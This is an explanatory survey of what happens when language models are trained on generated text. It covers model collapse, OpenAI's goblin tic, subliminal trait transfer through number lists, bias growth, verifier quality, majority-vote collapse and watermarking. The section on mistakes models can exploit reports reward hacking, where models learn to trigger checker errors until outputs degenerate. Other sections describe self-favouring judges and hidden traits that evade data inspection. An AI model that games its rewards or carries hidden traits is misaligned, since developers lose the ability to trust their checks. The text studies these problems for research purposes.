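Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* that indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects", and Xie and Hu describe collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. Some people go further and predict that future models must degrade. That prediction holds only if the web fills with generated text, developers train on it without selection, the older human text disappears, and the harm builds up from one generation of models to the next.

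The Pew Research Center analysis *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda and colleagues, 2026) used a detection program on almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, and the share had been rising since late 2022. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy and include human writing that a model had substantially edited. They also count pages, so they are a poor guide to the share of words in a training set.

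It is less likely that this text enters training unselected. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers are filtering their data better and that generated text has improved. Outsiders can't check how much generated text ends up in the training sets of the leading companies. A direct test would be to train identical models on web crawls from before and after ChatGPT's release. A difference between the models would be hard to interpret, though, because the newer crawl would also cover different events and websites.

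The weakest assumption is that human text disappears. Nobody deletes the web after training a model, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading laboratories have collected large amounts of older human writing. A developer who keeps such an archive can train a new model on it, so the defects are irreversible only for someone who has lost the original data. But an archive from 2022 doesn't cover later events. If Tarnwick opened a new bridge in 2026, models might write most of the pages about it, and pages repeating an early mistake could outnumber the correct ones.

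Whether the harm compounds depends on what one measures. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a simple model of pure replacement, the time until every output is the same grows with the amount of data. For a corpus the size of the web, it would take trillions of generations. But rare facts disappear much sooner. By the approximation for random losses given earlier, a fact with ten copies in the training data has an even chance of disappearing within about 29 generations, whatever the size of the corpus. Continuing to train models on the human pages prevents this.

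Models have improved greatly since 2022, even as generated text spread across the web, so any harm to their overall performance has been smaller than the gains from better methods, more computing power and more data. This is weak evidence about rare content, because ordinary benchmarks hardly test it. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare content and say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

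## Habits and traits passed on through generated training data

Recursive training can spread traits as well as erase them. A turn of phrase, a preference or a prejudice may become more common from one model to the next while the rest of the output stays as varied as before. Suppose that a chat model uses a favorite word in one reply out of 1,000, and its successor uses it in three. Over a million replies, the word now appears in 3,000 instead of 1,000, but perplexity, benchmark scores and counts of unique phrases barely change because the other 997 replies in every 1,000 are as good as before.

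*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what a particular reply needs to say. Benchmarks can overlook more serious changes too. The paper describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, but their standard benchmark scores held steady.

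### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented tic is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

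A few months later, mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 and clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) described a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt for the Nerdy personality included an instruction to be playful but no mention of goblins, so OpenAI examined the reinforcement learning used to train the personality. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with either word.

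The reward didn't explain the goblins in ordinary replies, because OpenAI had applied it only with the Nerdy prompt. But as goblin mentions increased during training in replies with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. For example, if mentions tripled from 10% to 30% of Nerdy replies, they would also roughly triple in the others, from 0.1% to 0.3%. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behavior rewarded under one prompt will appear only under that prompt.

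OpenAI describes the spread as a five-step loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some rewarded answers happen to contain a tic. The model then uses the tic more often in the answers it generates during training. Some of those answers go into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to produce the tic. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics.

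OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

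### Separating reward from reuse

The evidence that the reward mattered is fairly strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, so differences in subject can't explain the result. The reward may have been for a playful tone that often came with goblins, but training would have made the word more common either way. Mentions also dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this only confirms that its prompt had been eliciting goblins and doesn't show how the model learned to mention them.

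The evidence that reused text spread the habit is weaker. OpenAI found the words in the fine-tuning data but doesn't report training a copy of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so the words' rise in answers given without the Nerdy prompt could have come from reinforcement learning alone. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) instils the habit through fine-tuning alone, using replies that Qwen3-4B wrote under a Nerdy-style prompt. However, every one of those replies mentions a goblin, so the experiment doesn't show what effect occasional mentions in a large dataset would have.

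Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the two causes separately. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical tone. In each cycle, they then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on text written by the previous model. The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs.

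The exceptions were hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew in one series that began with 24 examples of it, but nearly vanished when the researchers started with 26. None of ten reruns with new random seeds reproduced the growth. When a trait did grow, the writing usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers, marking the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew across a wide range of settings when the weights carried over between cycles, often with little loss of coherence, but this growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original weights.

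Selecting which answers to train on can make a rare habit more common. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers and its successor copies a random sample of those answers, the expected rate stays at 1%. Suppose instead that the model writes two answers to every question and the developer keeps one for training. If the developer chooses an answer with a goblin over one without it 60% of the time, the rate grows by almost a fifth per round and reaches about 6% after ten rounds.

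So the reward probably made the word "goblin" more common, and reused text may have helped carry it into GPT-5.5. Something similar may have happened with "delve", another word that chat models overuse. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the network's architecture, the decoding method or the raw training data was responsible. Their results are consistent with preference training as the cause, but don't settle the question.

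### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Anyone who reads the training data can spot a habit such as mentioning goblins. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from generated text with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In a typical experiment, the teacher model has a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal. The researchers ask it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal. Cloud's team also saw traits pass through code and written reasoning.

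*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers trained and tested the student with Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With a prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. A preference for eagles, owls or cats also passed to the student, but one for dolphins did not. The effect appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

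### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. For example, a network might have only two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its tendency to name owls is a, and its tendency to write the number 747 is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 0.1, so the teacher also writes 747 more often.

The student's weights both start at zero, and it is trained only on the teacher's numbers. It matches them when a + b reaches 0.1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, since both contribute equally to the number, and stops when each is 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's tendency to name owls, although the word never appeared in its training data.

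The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

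$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. A small enough step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves the trait unchanged. If the two models start from different weights, the difference in their outputs isn't JΔ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, whereas many of the experiments used a prompt to give the teacher its trait.

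### How far the effect extends

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how complex a change it can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without the prompt used in its training.

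Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, even when they trained all its weights, and also between models that didn't share a starting point. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
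|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal after training on its numbers, from Tang and colleagues.*

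Sharing a starting point therefore makes transfer much easier but isn't required. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it had damaged the student's general language ability, so transfer may be weaker in practice.

The effect can also last for several generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and used each as the first teacher in a chain of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. When asked about animals, the teachers mentioned owls in all their answers, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth students in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their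 output passed the numbers-only filter, so other chains might preserve the trait less well. As in Roe's fine-tuning experiments, copying without selection weakened the trait.

### Social bias

Human text already contains a lot of prejudice. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether recursive training makes it worse. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies the model wrote. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other it wrote a new one after reading three real examples.

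After each round, the model chose between two professions for people in real biographies. If it recognised 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses would be 20 points. The overall gap is the root mean square of these gaps across professions, so large gaps count for more.

| Training text | Weights | Largest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | Carried forward | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
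| Continued biographies | Carried forward | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued biographies | Restarted each round | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| New biographies | Carried forward | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| New biographies | Restarted each round | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

*Results from Proskurina and colleagues. After the first training on human text, the gap was 13.2 and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 42.1%.*

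The gap between men and women grew in every series that used generated text and in none that used only human text, so the generated text seems to be the cause. With continued biographies and restarted weights, the gap rose to 17.5 in the first round but only to 17.9 by the fifth. With new biographies and carried-over weights, it grew and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model scored about as well as random guessing on four-option knowledge questions, so the gap may have narrowed because the model was failing at everything, for men and women alike.

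The gap also changed differently across professions. In the series with the largest gap, it grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women for nurses and from 21 to 49 in favour of men for attorneys, but shrank from 15 to 5 for rappers. The gap for physicians was 5, 44 and 12 points in the last three rounds, so the figures for single professions are very noisy. Two other tests of bias disagreed. One score doubled, while the share of cases in which the model preferred a stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

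Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual measures of quality decline. The first round with continued biographies supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the knowledge score hardly changed. But that score fell by ten points over all five rounds. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text became easier to predict.

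There is some evidence for other kinds of bias. Roe and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained repeatedly on political articles it had written.

### What filters miss

A word filter works only if the developer already knows which words to filter. OpenAI had to discover that raccoons and pigeons belonged on its list, and that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A fact-checker could catch the wrong year for the Tarnwick bridge, but a list of numbers contains no claims to check.

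A teacher model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers that each look ordinary. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern within a list. In Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference. For example, a neutral teacher might start 100 of 10,000 lists with 747, and a biased one 120. Each of those lists is harmless by itself, and with hundreds of possible numbers, chance alone would produce a difference this large for several of them.

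The signal doesn't always lie in the frequencies. In OLMo models, the random lists passed on only 5 to 36% of the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. Rewriting the data might therefore remove a trait, but it could also introduce one from the model that does the rewriting. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), preferences passed through faithful paraphrases even after heavy filtering of their content. The transfer was strong for two of the five traits and weak or absent for the others, and the experiment used only GPT-4.1 nano.

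In some kinds of distillation, the student learns mainly from the teacher's token probabilities rather than from the text. Tang and colleagues had students write continuations of ordinary web text while the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. They removed animal references from the text, but a preference for bears still passed to the student because the teacher gave bear-related words a higher probability wherever they could fit. When teacher and student were the same model, excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it. Transfer in this setting was not consistently stronger when teacher and student shared a starting model.

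Testing the finished student can also miss a trait. Without a system prompt, the tenth-generation students in Vo's experiment never mentioned owls, yet their internal activity had still shifted from the original model's in the same direction as their teachers'. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original model's activity, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, again without a system prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's, so a test for a preference for emerald could miss a new preference for a similar colour.

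Inspecting the data and questioning the student can both miss a trait, so it helps to know which model wrote the data. A developer can then examine that model and the text it learned from. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. The developer can also label the generated text by its origin, or choose a student with a different starting point from the teacher's, which greatly weakened the transfer through numbers.

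## Checking generated text before training on it

Developers can also check each generated text and train only on those that pass, because knowing which model wrote a text isn't enough to judge whether it is correct. This check is the main reason training on a model's own output can improve the model, because it adds information that the generator lacked or could not use.

### What selection adds

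In the usual cycle, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer trains the model on the accepted answers. The improved model can then start the next round.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much good material a model's unchecked output can contain. They trained a network on 200,000 solved examples to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. When the network listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices. Its top-ranked answer was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the network often produced a good answer without ranking it first.

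Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones keeps 54 right and 8 wrong, so 87% of the training data is correct. Now suppose the verifier shares many of the generator's errors. It may also believe, for example, that the Tarnwick bridge opened in 1894. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, it keeps 54 right and 32 wrong, and only 63% of the data is correct. In general, the correct share is

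$$\frac{a\,\phi}{a\,\phi+(1-a)\,\psi}$$

where a is the generator's accuracy, φ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Only the ratio of φ to ψ matters. A verifier that accepts 10% of both is very strict, but the data stays 60% correct.

A second round helps only if the verifier's mistakes vary. If the next model is right 87% of the time and the verifier makes mistakes at random, the new data will be 97% correct. If the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, they all pass again and the data stays 87% correct.

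Reinforcement learning with checkable answers runs this cycle continuously. A program compares a mathematical answer with a known solution, or runs a piece of code against tests, and gives each answer a score r of 1 or 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a common method, GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

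If six of ten answers are right, each right answer gets an A of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, whereas simple filtering only discards the wrong ones. If all ten are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes finding the right answer by itself.

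### How good the verifier has to be

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a simple problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, the new model will always be right if the generator's error rate is below φ/(φ + ψ) and always wrong if it is above. At that threshold, the kept data contains equal numbers of right and wrong labels. The thresholds for the two verifiers above are 82% and 53%, so in theory even the poor verifier is good enough for a generator that errs 40% of the time. A language model would gain less, because it learns to imitate the proportions of labels in its data instead of adopting the majority label.

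In the eigenvalue task, a network trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, which was trained on only 200,000 correct ones. A network trained on only the accurate generated answers was nearly twice as accurate as the generator.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large collection of news articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. They then kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on the full set of professional summaries. The selection relied on the professional summaries, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without human writing.

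A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. A Llama-3 model that wrote better summaries than the generator was hardly better than chance at selecting training data. Llama-2 did better by selecting the summaries it gave the lowest perplexity, and a model trained on those summaries outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that these examples were easier to learn from and that the additional articles supplied new information.

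### Mistakes that a model can exploit

Rad and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning improves the model when φ − ψ is positive, though more slowly when the difference is small, and that wrong answers take over when it is negative. The difference is 0.7 for one verifier in the example and 0.1 for the other, so both should eventually work. The researchers found the predicted switch at zero when they added random errors to the scores given to a small model learning to program.

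Real verifiers make systematic errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can learn to trigger this kind of error, so answers that exploit it can be rare at the start of training and become the usual output. In a third study, which used a language model as the judge, 94% of the outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

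Imperfect tests don't always make errors more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), software tests accepted some faulty programs, but training did not make those programs more common. Formal proof checkers are much less likely to accept a wrong proof. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that they confirm only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

### Where repeated selection ends

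*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds of training on verified synthetic data. In its theory, a linear regression model generates data, and a verifier accepts the points close enough to its own predictions. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's predictions, whether or not they are correct. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the result.

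Suppose real bridges cost 100 pounds more for every extra centimetre, the verifier's estimate is 95, and the first model's is 110. If each round halves the distance to 95, the model's next estimates are 102.5, 98.75, 96.9 and 95.9. The error falls from 10 to 1.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 5. A developer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that the method works, but by the tenth round the error would be about four times its lowest value.

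An experiment with handwritten digits matches the theory. An image generator was first trained on 500 real images, then retrained 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. Its FID, a measure of distance from real images, improved to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The improvement came from those 60,000 images, which the best verifier had learned from. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

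### Higher accuracy and less variety

Selection by preference can narrow a model's output even when nothing is wrong with the rejected text. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model users who choose a favourite among several generated images and publish only that one. If users choose among very many candidates, one round of retraining changes the probability of an output x to

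$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

where r(x) measures how much people like it. Two equally common ways of opening a story might differ in r by only 0.1. After ten rounds, the slightly preferred one would make up 73% of the pair, and after 50 rounds more than 99%. In the long run only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Mixing in real data at every round limits how far the model can move from it.

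People's tastes may also shift as they see more generated work. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that an option with an initial advantage can then come to dominate, unless developers add enough reference data.

A verifier that checks only correctness should in principle preserve the ratio between equally correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Perfect filtering followed by exact retraining gives A two thirds and B one third, the same ratio as before. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO the ratio grows until only A is left. The model samples A more often, so A receives more of the updates that raise its probability, which makes it more frequent still. Accuracy approaches 100% in both cases, but the model trained with GRPO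 no longer uses method B.

This loss matters when users can try several answers. Rad and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning mainly raises a model's success rate on a single attempt, but may shrink the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

Strict checkers also remove unusual but correct text. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most had failed because of their language, formatting or notation. A developer who trains only on accepted answers would therefore lose some of the tail of the distribution along with the errors.

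### Majority votes

When no answer key exists, a model's most common answer to a problem can stand in for the correct one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tested this by having Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarding every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model's best score on new problems was roughly the same as when it was trained with the true answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. The model eventually wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

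The early gains are real because rewarding agreement with the majority vote makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, training can raise that to nearly 100%. But if it gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 30%, the same training makes it give that wrong answer almost every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

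Scattered errors also provide some protection at the start. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority and correctly received no reward. This protection disappears as a model's answers become more alike. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising.

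Average accuracy can hide the damage. Across three models in another study, training on majority votes caused the models to lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learn to solve only 0.7%, yet their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

Developers can stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. They can also reward varied answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answering multiple-choice questions tended to choose the same letter every time. A bonus for variety prevented this only above a certain strength. Such a bonus gives the model no information about which answer is right, so outside checks probably help more. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one study, supplying true answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they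 chose them at random.

### Models as judges of their own work

Many kinds of text have no answer key or test, so developers ask a language model to judge them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that such judges recognise and favour their own output. If a judge prefers its own phrasing, training on the text it selects will make that phrasing more common in each round, much as OpenAI's reward made mentions of goblins more common.

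Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because different models make similar mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimates that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested self-review. Four models wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and each model trained on its selection. They repeated this five times. Some filters applied a fixed rule, either requiring programs to compile or rejecting those that were too short or repetitive. In self-review, the model kept the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it or that it rated most highly.

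| Model | Start | No review | Best fixed rule | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

*Percentage of HumanEval+ programming problems solved on one attempt after five rounds, from Song and colleagues.*

Every model got much worse under every filter. Song and colleagues prove that self-review becomes useless once a model gives all its likely programs the same chance of acceptance, and they conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Some measurements support this conclusion. After five rounds, 32% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder selected for itself ran successfully, compared with 33% without review and 90% with the compilation check. Models' ratings of their own programs could also rise while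 their benchmark performance fell.

The final scores, however, do not show that the outside checks were better. Self-review did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On another benchmark, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored higher with no review than with either filter in the table. The fixed rules were also very weak verifiers, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would have performed if people or task-specific tests had selected the programs.

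### Information from existing text

Generated text can also bring in outside information without a verifier, for example when a model rewrites pages written by people. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares these rewrites with model-written textbooks in more than 1,000 training runs, using models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of text.

Rephrased text alone trained models no faster than ordinary web text. A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster in the larger runs. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks remained worse.

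A larger generator did not always produce better training data. Rephrasings by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but those by a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion model's, and sometimes worse.

The speed-up may be smaller in practice. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so rephrasing did some of the cleaning that developers would normally do. The study also measured only how well models predict text.

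Text from other models can be informative too, because those models may have learned from data that the new one never saw. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found that models can benefit from one another's private data in this way but also become more alike.

### Using a model's own text to prevent forgetting

A model's own output can also help preserve its existing abilities. Fine-tuning on a new skill often damages a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Adding text sampled from the original model to the training data counteracts this. As the previous experiments on sharpening showed, exact samples from a model do not push it in any direction on average, but once training on the new skill has changed the weights, the same samples pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

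In 2024 Zhaorui Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite new training answers in its own words before learning from them, and it forgot less than when it trained on the original wording. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2026. They showed a model a worked example and used its predictions to teach a copy that could not see the example. In both methods the new skill comes from outside the model, while using the model's own wording keeps the changes to its weights small. Neither method corrects the model's existing errors, so a model that wrongly dates the Tarnwick bridge to 1894 would probably keep doing so.

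## Finding and removing machine-written text

A developer who can't tell whether a text is correct may still be able to tell that a machine wrote it and leave it out of the training data. Google's translation researchers already had a reason to do this in 2011, because their systems learned from web pages that existed in two languages, and many of those pages were machine translations.

### Marking translations with a secret hash

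Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched the code of web pages available in two languages for automatic translation modules. Pages with a module made up 50.6% of the Tagalog-English data, 44.5% of the Hindi-English data and 41.9% of the Galician-English data, the three highest shares. These figures cover only text that exists in two languages, not all Tagalog or Hindi text on the web. The search would also have missed machine translations that people had pasted in by hand.

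The researchers' solution was to mark Google's own translations so that it could recognise them later. A sentence usually has several translations of nearly equal quality, and the choice among them can carry a hidden signal:

1. The program produces 100 alternative translations of a sentence.
2. It puts each one through a secret hash function, which turns the text into a string of bits. The bits look random, but the same text always gives the same ones.
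3. It publishes an alternative with many ones, as long as the translation isn't much worse than the best available.
4. When the company later finds a document on the web, it hashes the sentences and counts the ones.

In unmarked text, about half the bits are ones. A document with 1,000 bits should therefore have about 500, give or take 16. The probability of at least 550 is

$$P(X \ge 550) = \sum_{i=550}^{1000} \binom{1000}{i}\, 2^{-1000} \approx 0.001$$

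About one unmarked document in a thousand would have that many. At that rate, a crawl of a billion human documents would produce nearly a million false alarms.

Venugopal and colleagues used a looser threshold, which should flag 5% of unmarked text. For French, the test detected 85% of the marked text, and the marking lowered translation quality by 0.2 BLEU points. For Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, it detected more than 90%.

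Changing a single word changes all the bits of a sentence's hash. The researchers therefore tried hashing every run of three to five words separately, so that an edit would affect only the runs containing the changed word. This lowered the share of French text caught to 77%. They did not report whether translation systems improved when trained on the filtered data.

### Watermarks in current models

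Current watermarks work on single tokens instead of finished sentences. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a set of pseudo-random numbers, which influence the choice of the next token. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and test whether a text follows them more closely than expected by chance. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs and adds a new one.

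| Design | How it chooses a token | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | Raises the scores of a secret set of tokens | Distorts the model's probabilities |
| Gumbel-max | Combines each token's probability with a secret number | Gives the same answer whenever the prompt is the same |
| SynthID-Text | Holds a tournament among likely tokens | Is harder to detect than TextSeal at equal variety |
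| TextSeal | Switches at random between two Gumbel-max keys | Still gives somewhat less varied answers |

The green-list watermark is the easiest to understand. In the earlier four-word example, "the" had a probability of 0.33. If "the" is the only green word and the watermark adds 3 to its score, its probability rises to 0.91. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words everywhere, but it still distorts each choice.

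Gumbel-max avoids this distortion. Each token v gets a secret number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the highest value of

$$R_v^{\,1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for it. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.6 and a secret number of 0.5, while "In" has 0.4 and 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the program writes "In". Averaged over all possible secret numbers, it writes "In" exactly 40% of the time.

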